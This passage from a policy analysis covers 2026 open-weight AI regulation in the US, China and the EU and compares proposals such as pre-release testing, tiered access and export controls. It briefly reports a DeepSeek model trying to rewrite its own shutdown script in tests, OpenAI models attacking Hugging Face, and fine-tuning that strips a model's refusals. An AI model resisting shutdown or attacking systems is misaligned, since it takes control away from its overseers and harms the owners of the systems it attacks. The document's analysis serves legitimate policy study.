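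The exemption can also be defended on practical grounds. The framework was for models with the best hacking ability, and in early August no open model had it. Kimi K3 had just failed to fully exploit any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. Without the exemption, small American developers would have had to prepare for a process designed for OpenAI and Anthropic. Washington also had no obvious way to make a Chinese company submit its model in advance, so formally including Chinese models might have achieved very little.

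In August the defenders had the stronger argument. Their case weakened a few weeks later, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and it would weaken further if an American company published the weights of a model that strong. The government could reasonably ask such a company for a test before release, and it would be strange to exempt the company because it planned to publish the weights. An exemption based on capability, which Reflection requested in June, would avoid this problem.

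### What had happened by December

Lambert had predicted restrictions once an open model reached Mythos's level. Z.ai published such a model around the end of August, but no restrictions followed. Instead, on 1 September Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) says the bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticises this as a double standard. By its account, the bill would require regular public announcements about the risks of using models from "foreign adversary" countries, but would not stop anyone from using them.

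The administration's support for open models had limits too. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found that a 24-page national security strategy published in August never mentioned open weights or open-source software. The strategy listed 15 critical technologies, with 12 subfields under artificial intelligence. The omission is weak evidence of hostility, because the strategy stated that its lists were not comprehensive and the White House still had to produce a separate plan for AI. But it suggests that open models were not yet a settled priority across the government.

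Pressure returned in November, this time on companies that use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, says the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped to discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Airbnb replied that its AI ran "overwhelmingly" on American models, and that it used a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

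NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan For US Firms* notes that in September Reuters found an Alibaba model on a federal website, where it helped people search proposed regulations. In November, the two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb asked for a ban on the use of Chinese open models by federal agencies and contractors.

The Straits Times reports that Trump and his vice-president, J.D. Vance, were both personally involved in returning Huang to his job after he lost it, partly because they regarded him as the defender of American open-weight models. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for open-weight models had been the administration's clear and long-standing policy. "Long-standing" is an overstatement, since officials had been considering bans four months earlier. The statement is not binding, but it would make a general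 ban in the following weeks embarrassing.

| Measure | Whom it would affect | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Anthropic | Ban on Fable over by early August |
| Voluntary tests before release | American developers of leading closed models | Final since August, open models exempt |
| "Kill switch" bill | Developers of risky models | Unveiled in July, no reported passage |
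| Ban on Chinese open models | American users | Discussed in July, not adopted |
| Sanctions for distillation | Chinese developers | Threatened in July, none reported |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Publishers and users of open models | Advanced on 1 September, no reported passage |
| Duty to disclose use of Chinese AI | American companies | Under discussion, no reported decision |
| Bar on Chinese open models in government | Federal agencies and contractors | Requested by House chairmen in November, not adopted |

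Lambert's forecast had about five weeks left to run. He was right that an open model would soon match Mythos, but so far wrong about what the government would do. Someone who gave his forecast a 70% chance in July, and thought the ban equally likely to come at any time in the six months, would now put the chance at about 32%, because about four fifths of the period had passed without a ban. The exemption and the White House's statement would lower it further. If the government accepted the House chairmen's request before 12 January, Lambert could claim to have predicted the first step, but not the ban or indefinite delay he thought most likely.

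He had forecast what would happen if open models had no champion, but they soon had one. His warning may have helped make the forecast fail, since he had asked for a coalition and one appeared twelve days later. However, there is no evidence that Huang acted because of him, and the reports about Kimi K3 would have alarmed Nvidia anyway.

### Why closed models came first

Closed models came under pressure first partly because they were more capable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were the first to show the hacking ability that worried officials, and the summer's best-known accidents also involved closed models. But capability cannot be the whole explanation, because the government kept its exemption after GLM-5.3.

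Closed models are also easier to restrict by law than open ones. Anthropic has offices, customers and executives in the United States, and the government needed only to order one company to end access to Fable 5 everywhere. To restrict an open model, officials would have to choose whether to target its developer, the companies that host it or the people who use it. The developer of a leading open model is usually in China. The hosts and users are often American businesses, which can complain to their representatives in Congress that they did nothing wrong.

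Those businesses were well organised by late July. A restriction on open weights threatened chip sales, cloud services and hundreds of start-ups, whereas a restriction on Anthropic hurt one company and its customers and helped some of its rivals. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, told Reuters that a political setback for Huang could be "a harbinger for a crackdown on open weights". Supporters of restrictions had no comparable alliance, and their most prominent ally, Amodei, opposed a ban and sold a competing product.

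Competition with China was the coalition's most useful argument because it appealed to people who disagreed about safety. If American companies published fewer models, Chinese ones would fill the gap. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* made the conservative case in October that the United States had to lead in open models as well as at the frontier. But the same rivalry is also the main reason to restrict Chinese models, so American policy came to depend on where a model was made, with praise for domestic open weights and growing suspicion of foreign ones. This protects American developers, who publish few open models near the frontier, better than it protects the Chinese models that Americans use.

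The diplomatic calendar probably helped Chinese developers for a while. Trump was due to receive Xi in September, less than two months after the framework meeting, and banning Moonshot's or DeepSeek's models just before the summit would have provoked Beijing. Officials were still trying to avoid that when they discussed the disclosure plan in November.

### What could reverse the exemption

The government could withdraw the exemption as easily as it granted it, since Congress never voted on it and the framework was not public. The most likely cause would be a serious attack on American targets using a downloaded model. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and members of the House responded two days later with a bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or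 restrict risky models. This power would do little against an open model that people had already downloaded, so after a comparable attack with open weights, legislators would probably try to regulate the release of weights.

Smaller incidents have not been enough to bring about restrictions. When the FBI warned in November that attackers had used DeepSeek's models against South Korean financial institutions, the strongest new measure the administration was reportedly considering was a disclosure requirement. An attack that harmed Americans, cut off power or closed a hospital would presumably provoke a stronger reaction, if investigators could trace it to a particular model.

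A break with China could also change the policy, even without an attack. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American technology through distillation. If relations worsen, the government could still act on the accusations against Moonshot. Such sanctions could make it hard for American hosts to offer Moonshot's Kimi models, regardless of how dangerous the models are.

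American open models are safer from a sudden reversal, but their protection depends on a few people. Trump and Vance valued Huang as their defender, and he had already resigned once over a scandal that also involved a woman suspected of spying for China. If he left again, or if Nvidia no longer needed open models to sell chips, the coalition would lose its leader. Voters would probably not object if the White House then extended its tests to open models, since most already want compulsory tests. A ban on downloads would be harder to pass, and after an attack the government would probably begin by banning specific Chinese models, which it had already considered in July.

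## Whether China, Europe and others would restrict too

An American limit on open weights would achieve little while Chinese companies kept publishing the leading models, so Chinese policy matters most. On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) notes that Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3 the day before the speech. Some observers concluded from Xi's words that Beijing had committed itself to open weights.

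Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they overlook what Xi said about risk. The second of the speech's four points was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and Xi closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. His phrase about open source comes from a 2017 national plan, which predates large language models. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He adds that officials could have stopped the release of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, by law or by other means, so they evidently found the risk acceptable at the time.

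### Rules China already has

China's main regulation on generative AI, from 2023, applies to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that it mostly concerns content, intellectual property and users' rights. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals, which amounted to licences. Approval has since become more like registration, though companies still have to run many tests, mostly on political and social content, and submit the results.

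TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the technical requirements behind these tests. 24.KG's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the version in force since November 2025. A company must check its training material and find at least 96% of it "safe", and its chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions likely to draw a forbidden answer. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. Fine-tuning downloaded weights can also remove the refusals that the chatbot test measures.

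The system could still matter for open weights, because regulators could add a hacking test to it without setting up a new authority. Sheehan thinks China is about as well prepared for that kind of threat as a country can be.

China's newer rules deal with agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that three Chinese agencies issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If the final standard required every developer to be able to block its agents, it would effectively rule out open release.

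### The export proposal of October 2026

China came closest to restricting weights on 16 October, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 20 November, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, still treated the additions as a proposal.

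Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of capability.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines which models would meet these conditions. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had met the first, since the largest had used about a fifth of the required computing power. Four had met the second by passing 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. The third could cover almost any prominent model, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking and counts measures as different as safety and number of uses.

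The size limit is poorly suited to stopping dangerous models from spreading. Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters, so GLM-5.3 falls below the limit despite its hacking ability. Regulators could restrict GLM-5.3 only through its rank or through a separate entry for tools that find software flaws. A company could also design its next model to stay just under the limit.

The draft is lenient on open release. Technology that is already public would be exempt. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the commerce ministry has promised automatic licences to companies that open-source their AI technology, so they could export almost as soon as they had declared what they were sending. Selling access to a restricted model over the internet would not count as an export, but installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would.

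But automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies, and the draft prohibits others outright, including AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. If regulators decided that a new general-purpose model fell under that entry, its developer could not publish it, although an equally capable model already public would be exempt. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, also warns companies not to rely on the easier treatment until the ministries include it in the final rules.

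One part took effect immediately, on 16 October, and requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including by licensing weights for use abroad. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a state media account wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and completed their open releases. Registration caused little delay, but the government now learns of such releases in advance and could start requiring companies to get permission.

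### What companies held back

Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn, though no order to do so has been reported. Ding and Anderson found that Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both acted after the export proposal and after China's economic planning agency promised faster work on safety standards. They may have been guessing what regulators would soon require.

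On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives its size as 2.4 trillion parameters, above the proposed limit. The draft would have given Alibaba an automatic licence to publish, so the limit may not explain the decision, despite the timing. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, as it had done at first with Qwen 3.8-Max. It promised to make smaller versions available soon, according to *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (The Straits Times).

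On 3 December, DeepSeek published conditions for its future releases, which include limits on opening weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model now needs one approval before DeepSeek offers it online and another before the company publishes the weights. The distinction matters because a downloaded copy runs without the provider's filters. About a week before DeepSeek published the conditions, the safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with those filters on and 40% with them off.

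DeepSeek will decide whether to release each new model openly by comparing it with the strongest model people can already download and with the leading closed models. This is a marginal-risk test whose baseline rises after each release. DeepSeek set the policy itself, so it can change the policy.

American chip policy could slow the supply of open weights more than any Chinese rule has so far, so late models are not necessarily evidence of Chinese restraint. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that the release may slip to 2027 because of an American rule. Since 19 November, that rule has limited how much advanced computing power some data centres outside China can rent to Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company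 might go more than a year between major releases, instead of about six months, if it lost all access to computing abroad.

### Will Beijing go further?

Hacking is the most likely reason China would restrict open weights. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might change soon as models like GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. In August, Webster thought the danger could eventually lead China to restrict open weights, but evidently had not done so yet. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about two weeks later. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure. A freely downloadable Chinese model of similar ability could pose the same threat.

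Beijing may also want leverage over other countries. ChinaTalk describes the export list as a set of technologies in which China's dominance gives it that leverage, and recent additions have mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries. Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had already discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examines that report. As Chinese models improve, the government gives up more by letting companies release them openly. Stanford HAI judged in December 2025 that state support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

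But China gains a lot from openness. Webster lists prestige, customers for Chinese cloud services and pressure on expensive American rivals. Publishing weights also suits companies that are short of chips, because much of the computing needed to run the model then happens on other people's machines. And China has made openness part of its diplomacy. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July and which is meant to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Ending open release soon afterwards would embarrass China.

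Webster doubts the common expectation that the Communist Party will close the models for fear that dissidents will use them. The largest models need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who wanted to reach many Chinese citizens would still have to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts.

A general ban therefore looks unlikely in the next few months. Regulators seem more likely to leave most models alone and examine the few that worry them, which the Jamestown Foundation calls "tiered governance". Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* likewise reads the October draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, rather than a decision to do so. The companies might not resist restrictions very hard. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some laboratories are divided over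 openness, including Moonshot, where the research team favoured openness.

### Europe's rules for downloadable models

The European Union already has binding rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties if it also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

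The licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says in its guidelines that a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or adds conditions for companies with many users. Models under the MIT licence, such as LongCat-2.5, should meet this requirement. The largest open version of Qwen 3.8 probably does not, because Alibaba limits its commercial use.

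Developers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Chinese draft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was below the Act's threshold and that the largest Chinese models were at about twice the threshold. Developers above the threshold have four further duties, and publishing the weights makes most of them harder to carry out.

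| Duty | Before publishing weights | After publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model, including by attacking it | Possible | Possible on the original, not on every modified copy |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Filter the training data, train refusals, or withhold the weights | Warn users or publish a better version, but not recall copies |
| Track and report serious incidents | Possible in trials | Only incidents that other people notice and report |
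| Protect the model against theft | Possible | No longer meaningful |

The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply, reflects some of these limits. Its protections against theft apply only until the developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code also acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse after release, and emphasises documentation, warnings to users and safeguards before release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how both the Act and the Code address hacking with open models.

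One gap in these rules is that they may impose no duties on someone who removes a model's safeguards. The Commission's guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Criminal law may still apply to what the person does with the model.

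The Act does not ban open release, but a strict regulator could use it to stop one. A developer that found a serious risk in tests, and had no safeguard that would survive fine-tuning, could not easily claim to have reduced the risk if it published the weights. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The new powers have not kept Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan from releasing the weights of large models since then. Four months is too short to show how strict the Commission will be, particularly as models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

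Europe also has limited influence over the supply of open models. Mistral, which is reported to have committed to the Code, is almost the only European company that publishes large models. The Act covers foreign developers who offer models in Europe, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European business. Such a company could also prohibit use in Europe in its licence, which would stop law-abiding businesses but not attackers.

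Britain had no specific rules for open weights when Özcan and colleagues reviewed its policy in July 2025, and they expected an AI bill that year. The government's update on AI in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models. Britain's main contribution is the AI Security Institute, whose tests of models like Kimi K3 inform other governments but do not bind developers.

### Why other countries want their own copies

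Many governments can neither train a model near the frontier nor control the companies that do. They saw the risk in this in June 2026. The 22 June issue of *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a city government centre in Shenzhen, listed an American order barring foreign users from two AI models. The order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. By 6 July the centre was reporting that the Commerce Department had withdrawn it. Losing a model for a few weeks is a nuisance for most companies, but it could be much worse for a tax office or a hospital that had built its systems around one. Nobody abroad had a say in when the order would end.

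People who had downloaded an open model kept using it throughout. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that, for India, open weights break a dependence that "lets one government switch off national capability overnight". The editorial accepts that the risks are real but treats them as problems to work on. It adds that the rules Anthropic wants would probably favour companies that already have the most computing power.

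A downloaded copy protects a country only partly. It keeps working but does not improve, so after a year without new releases its owner would be well behind. Running it also requires chips, and the American rule on overseas data centres shows that the United States can limit access to computing outside its borders. New releases also depend mainly on China. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warns that the October draft leaves Indian companies unsure about future releases and the terms of commercial use.

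Such a country is safest using suppliers under different governments. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any year that Washington cuts off closed models, and an independent 10% chance that Beijing stops the release of open ones. A country that can use either would lose both in only 1% of years. An agreement between the United States and China to restrict open weights would remove that protection, because it would end the open supply and leave only closed models. The Indian or Brazilian government could see such an agreement more as two powers dividing a market than as a safety measure.

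### What each government would do in the game

American companies keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, even though the White House exempted open models from its tests. China is therefore close to being the only state that allows open release in the two-state game, which gains 3 and suffers harm H. It would do better to stop allowing open release if H were above 3. It did not stop after GLM-5.3, so the Chinese government apparently puts H below 3, at least for now.

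The Chinese government may be right about the harm to China. The known victims of attackers using DeepSeek's models were mostly in other countries, and an open model that helps criminals attack South Korean banks harms China much less than it harms South Korea. A serious attack on Chinese infrastructure would probably change the government's estimate faster than any foreign argument.

Suppose both governments put H at 2.5. China then gains 0.5 by publishing alone, so it would want more than 0.5 in return for stopping. The United States gains 1.5 from using China's free models but still loses 1 overall, so it would offer up to 1 for joint restraint, and the two could strike a deal. If both put H at 2, China would want more than 1 and the United States would offer at most 0.5, so there would be no deal. The obvious thing to offer is access to chips, but chips would also help China train stronger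 models.

China could keep such a bargain more easily than most states because it now has a register of planned releases and may soon be able to refuse licences. Whether it would want to is less certain. Its conduct suggests it might keep to a narrow agreement on the most dangerous abilities. Its companies have been removing hacking functions without a treaty, and the October announcement also proposes a ban on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous. The commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries, on equal terms, against the uncontrolled spread of AI. But an agreement to limit open models in general would conflict with the automatic licences in the ministry's draft and with China's promises to poorer countries.

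China could also restrict alone. If its models became good enough to sell everywhere, it would gain less by giving them away, and the payoff of 3 in the game would shrink. Alibaba may already have reached that point with Qwen4-Max. Such a restriction would reduce the supply of open weights without any agreement, but it would last only as long as closed models were more profitable.

The European Union would be a dependable partner in restricting open weights, because its rules apply whatever other governments do. It gives up little by restricting them, since it publishes few large models and mainly benefits from those published elsewhere. Britain is in a similar position but has fewer rules. Neither can do much to protect itself if China continues to publish open models.

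India and similar countries gain from free models and have no near-frontier releases of their own to give up. Those that estimate the harm at below 1.5 would be worse off under joint restraint, even before counting the protection open weights give them against being cut off. They could not break an agreement today, but the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland already fund open models, and France has Mistral. If the United States and China both stopped publishing, the next developer to release a good model would have no competition for users of open models.

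## Proposals for coordinating on open release

Any plan to limit open release has to deal with developers who decline to join it. The plans available in 2026 ranged from tests that every government would have to require to software repairs that one company can make alone. They can be compared by who has to agree, what they would stop, how much they would burden lawful users, and what happens if one supplier stays out.

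To see how the proposals differ, suppose a Chinese company has finished an open-weight model and plans to publish it in two weeks. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It is the only open model that hacks as well as the strongest closed model from eight months earlier. The company has no offices or property in the United States or Europe. The eight-month lag is realistic. CAISI, the American testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

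| Proposal | Who must agree | What it would stop | Cost to lawful users | If one supplier stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests before release | Every state where someone can train such a model | Release of models that fail | Delay, and the loss of models that fail | Attackers use the untested model |
| Tiered release | Developers, or governments that can bind them | Public download of the riskiest models | Vetting, and no private copy for most people | Users and attackers move to the public model |
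| Voluntary framework | The developer alone | Releases the developer judges too dangerous | Usually a short wait | A rival publishes anyway |
| Export controls on weights | One government | Releases from its own country | Identity checks or lost access | Another country supplies the model |
| Chip controls and action on distillation | The few countries that supply advanced chips | Nothing already trained, but later models come more slowly | Fewer cheap models | Smugglers or Chinese chipmakers fill part of the gap |
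| A fixed delay | Every developer near the frontier | Early release | Months of waiting | The first to publish wins the users |
| Faster defence | Nobody, in most cases | Attacks, not releases | The expense of repairs | It still works |

### Compulsory testing

Dario Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to be tested before release. Anthropic's July statement lists three things to test for: hacking, biological weapons and alignment problems, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Most users of open models would notice no difference, because they use small ones.

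The same test would be harder for open models to pass, because their developers cannot rely on filters or vet their users. Applying it equally would therefore block more open releases than closed ones. Amodei would presumably accept that result, since he wants testing to settle whether open models carry extra risk. But a test only measures what a model can do. Someone must still decide how much capability is too much, and Amodei specifies neither a limit nor a way to check that developers comply.

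An August article in Tech Policy Press also argued for treating open and closed models alike. It opposed any ban on open models but saw no reason to exempt them from rules on risk, because even their everyday use has foreseeable dangers. In the United States, rules that let the government refuse permission to publish weights could face a constitutional challenge because they may restrict speech. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should protect free speech regardless. A deadline for officials to decide and a right of appeal would be obvious protections, and both would also reduce the burden on developers.

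If only America and Europe required tests, the company in the example could publish its model from China untested. American businesses might then lose access to the model while criminals downloaded it. Amodei accepts that testing has to be global and include China. Chinese regulators could test the model with its refusals removed and discover its hacking ability while it was still on the company's servers. They could then order a delay or decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

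Domestic testing is still useful if China does not take part. A thorough test of the closed model eight months earlier would have shown defenders roughly what an open model would soon be able to do. Two writers in Lawfare go further and call it a fallacy that the United States should not regulate AI because China will not. They are right about closed models, because the government can regulate the American companies that develop them. But the argument they reject has a good deal of truth for open weights, because a strict American rule would not restrict the supply of Chinese models.

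### Degrees of openness

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a choice between open and closed. Most models would stay fully open. The weights of a model that exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers who proved their identity and agreed to security rules. Scientists already get sensitive data this way from dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, and from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, where they run the model on someone else's machines without holding the weights.

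A developer would have to show that moving a model to a more open tier was safe. It could do this with a safety case, which links each precise claim about a system to evidence. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds because international standards bodies work too slowly. They also want experts on particular weapons to have a permanent role, similar to that of the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on new chemistry. Where the evidence is secret, an institute could study it with the intelligence agencies and publish only the resulting guidance.

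This plan burdens safety researchers less than a ban would, since they keep some access to the weights, but it burdens everyone else more. A hospital that wanted a private copy would have to apply for it, and a small company might not qualify. Developers would have to pay for the vetting and the sandboxes, though a consortium that shared the cost of training a model would already have a list of first recipients. Özcan and colleagues also concede that models may eventually become too capable to release safely at any tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

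In the example, the company might send its weights to 100 vetted security firms and universities and let everyone else use a hosted version. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 20 recipients, it would be 18%. The first Llama leaked within about a week of going to approved researchers. Still, a leak after three months would give defenders a three-month head start.

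A rival could also make the arrangement pointless by publishing a similar model. Özcan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights closed. DeepSeek then published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but nobody was required to check before its release.

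### A framework from inside the open camp

A developer can act on a voluntary framework without waiting for anybody. The one that Tse and colleagues wrote with Z.ai asks developers to judge a release on four dimensions:

- The deployment environment is where and under what rules people will run the model.
- The threat source is who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as the developer.
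- The enabling capability is what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together exceed what resilience can absorb. There is no formula for this, and Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each dimension. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year, once defenders have caught up.

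Tse and colleagues propose more cautious thresholds for open models than for closed ones. A developer has to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through retraining, and cannot choose who receives it. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability. They do not say how much lower, which leaves a developer under commercial pressure a lot of discretion.

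Resilience is hard to apply to open weights because everyone can download them on the same day. Chinese banks may be ready for a model that could still cripple a hospital in a poorer country. A developer that took the idea seriously would have to plan for the least prepared society or decide that harm there was acceptable.

The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers release green models straight to the public, stage or restrict the release of yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. The model in the example is hard to place. Tse and colleagues recommend only light checks for models well below the closed frontier, and a model eight months behind might qualify, but it could still cross a red line for hacking. Applying the red line first would be sensible, since the harm depends on what the model can do. If the company put the model in the yellow zone, it would probably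 publish in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, which would delay the release by a few weeks.

Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out loss of control, the danger that a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse than closed release does, and promise to add it to their framework if such evidence appears. The best-known escapes in the summer of 2026 give them some support, since they involved closed American models. But Concordia AI's own tests in late November suggest that open release does add to the danger. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script much more often without the provider's filters, which downloaded copies lack. That is one test of one model, but it is the kind of evidence Tse and colleagues said they would consider, and Amodei already wants testers to look for such behaviour.

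The framework is voluntary for Alibaba, Moonshot and Meituan, and a company that follows it can stop when a rival gets ahead. Tse and colleagues therefore want the websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, to check users' identities and watch for abuse. These checks would stop some casual abusers, but restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy.

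### Where export controls can still act

Governments have more power than a website to restrict open weights, but mostly before the weights are published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. A state might intervene when a developer buys or rents chips, trains a model, stores the finished weights or publishes them, and later when other companies host the model or customers use it. After publication, the state can restrict only the hosts and users who obey its laws.

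The American order against Anthropic in June shows how blunt these controls are even for a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. National Law Review reports that the order came in an unpublished letter. Khawam says Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and Fable came back on 1 July with extra safeguards. At a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that shutting off access like this would harm American AI companies too.

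The same rule would effectively ban the release of an American open model, because a developer cannot publish a file for Americans only. According to an article in Just Security, export controls would force open developers to check identities, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would have no effect in the example, because the model isn't American.

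China's controls could apply to the company, but their effect would depend on how officials classified the model. It falls below both the size and computing limits in the October draft. However, as the best open model at hacking, it would probably appear in the top ten of some ranking, which would be enough to make it a restricted technology. The company would then need a licence, which the draft makes automatic for open release. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that no procedure yet exists for automatic technology licences, but that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. At that pace, the company could keep to its two-week timetable.

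But the draft would also prohibit the export of some AI that generates malicious code, while Akin lists AI that helps people find vulnerabilities as only restricted. A model that is very good at hacking does both. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that a system's category may depend on whether it is mainly meant for sensitive uses, which would make a general coding model less likely to be prohibited. Regulators could therefore approve the example model in about two weeks or forbid its release, and the company might not know which until it asked.

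The choice would matter most to lawful users abroad. A prohibition would deny the model to an Indian software company that wanted to run it privately. If officials only restricted the model, the company could still use it through the developer's website. Colville thinks Beijing mainly wants to monitor releases, but notes that the rules would also let it delay or block them later. China disrupted the supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary licences slowly. For now, the company would only have to register. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal on 3 December. Because the final rules would exempt anything already public, ChinaTalk sees a reason for companies to hurry their releases, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage.

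### Chips and distillation

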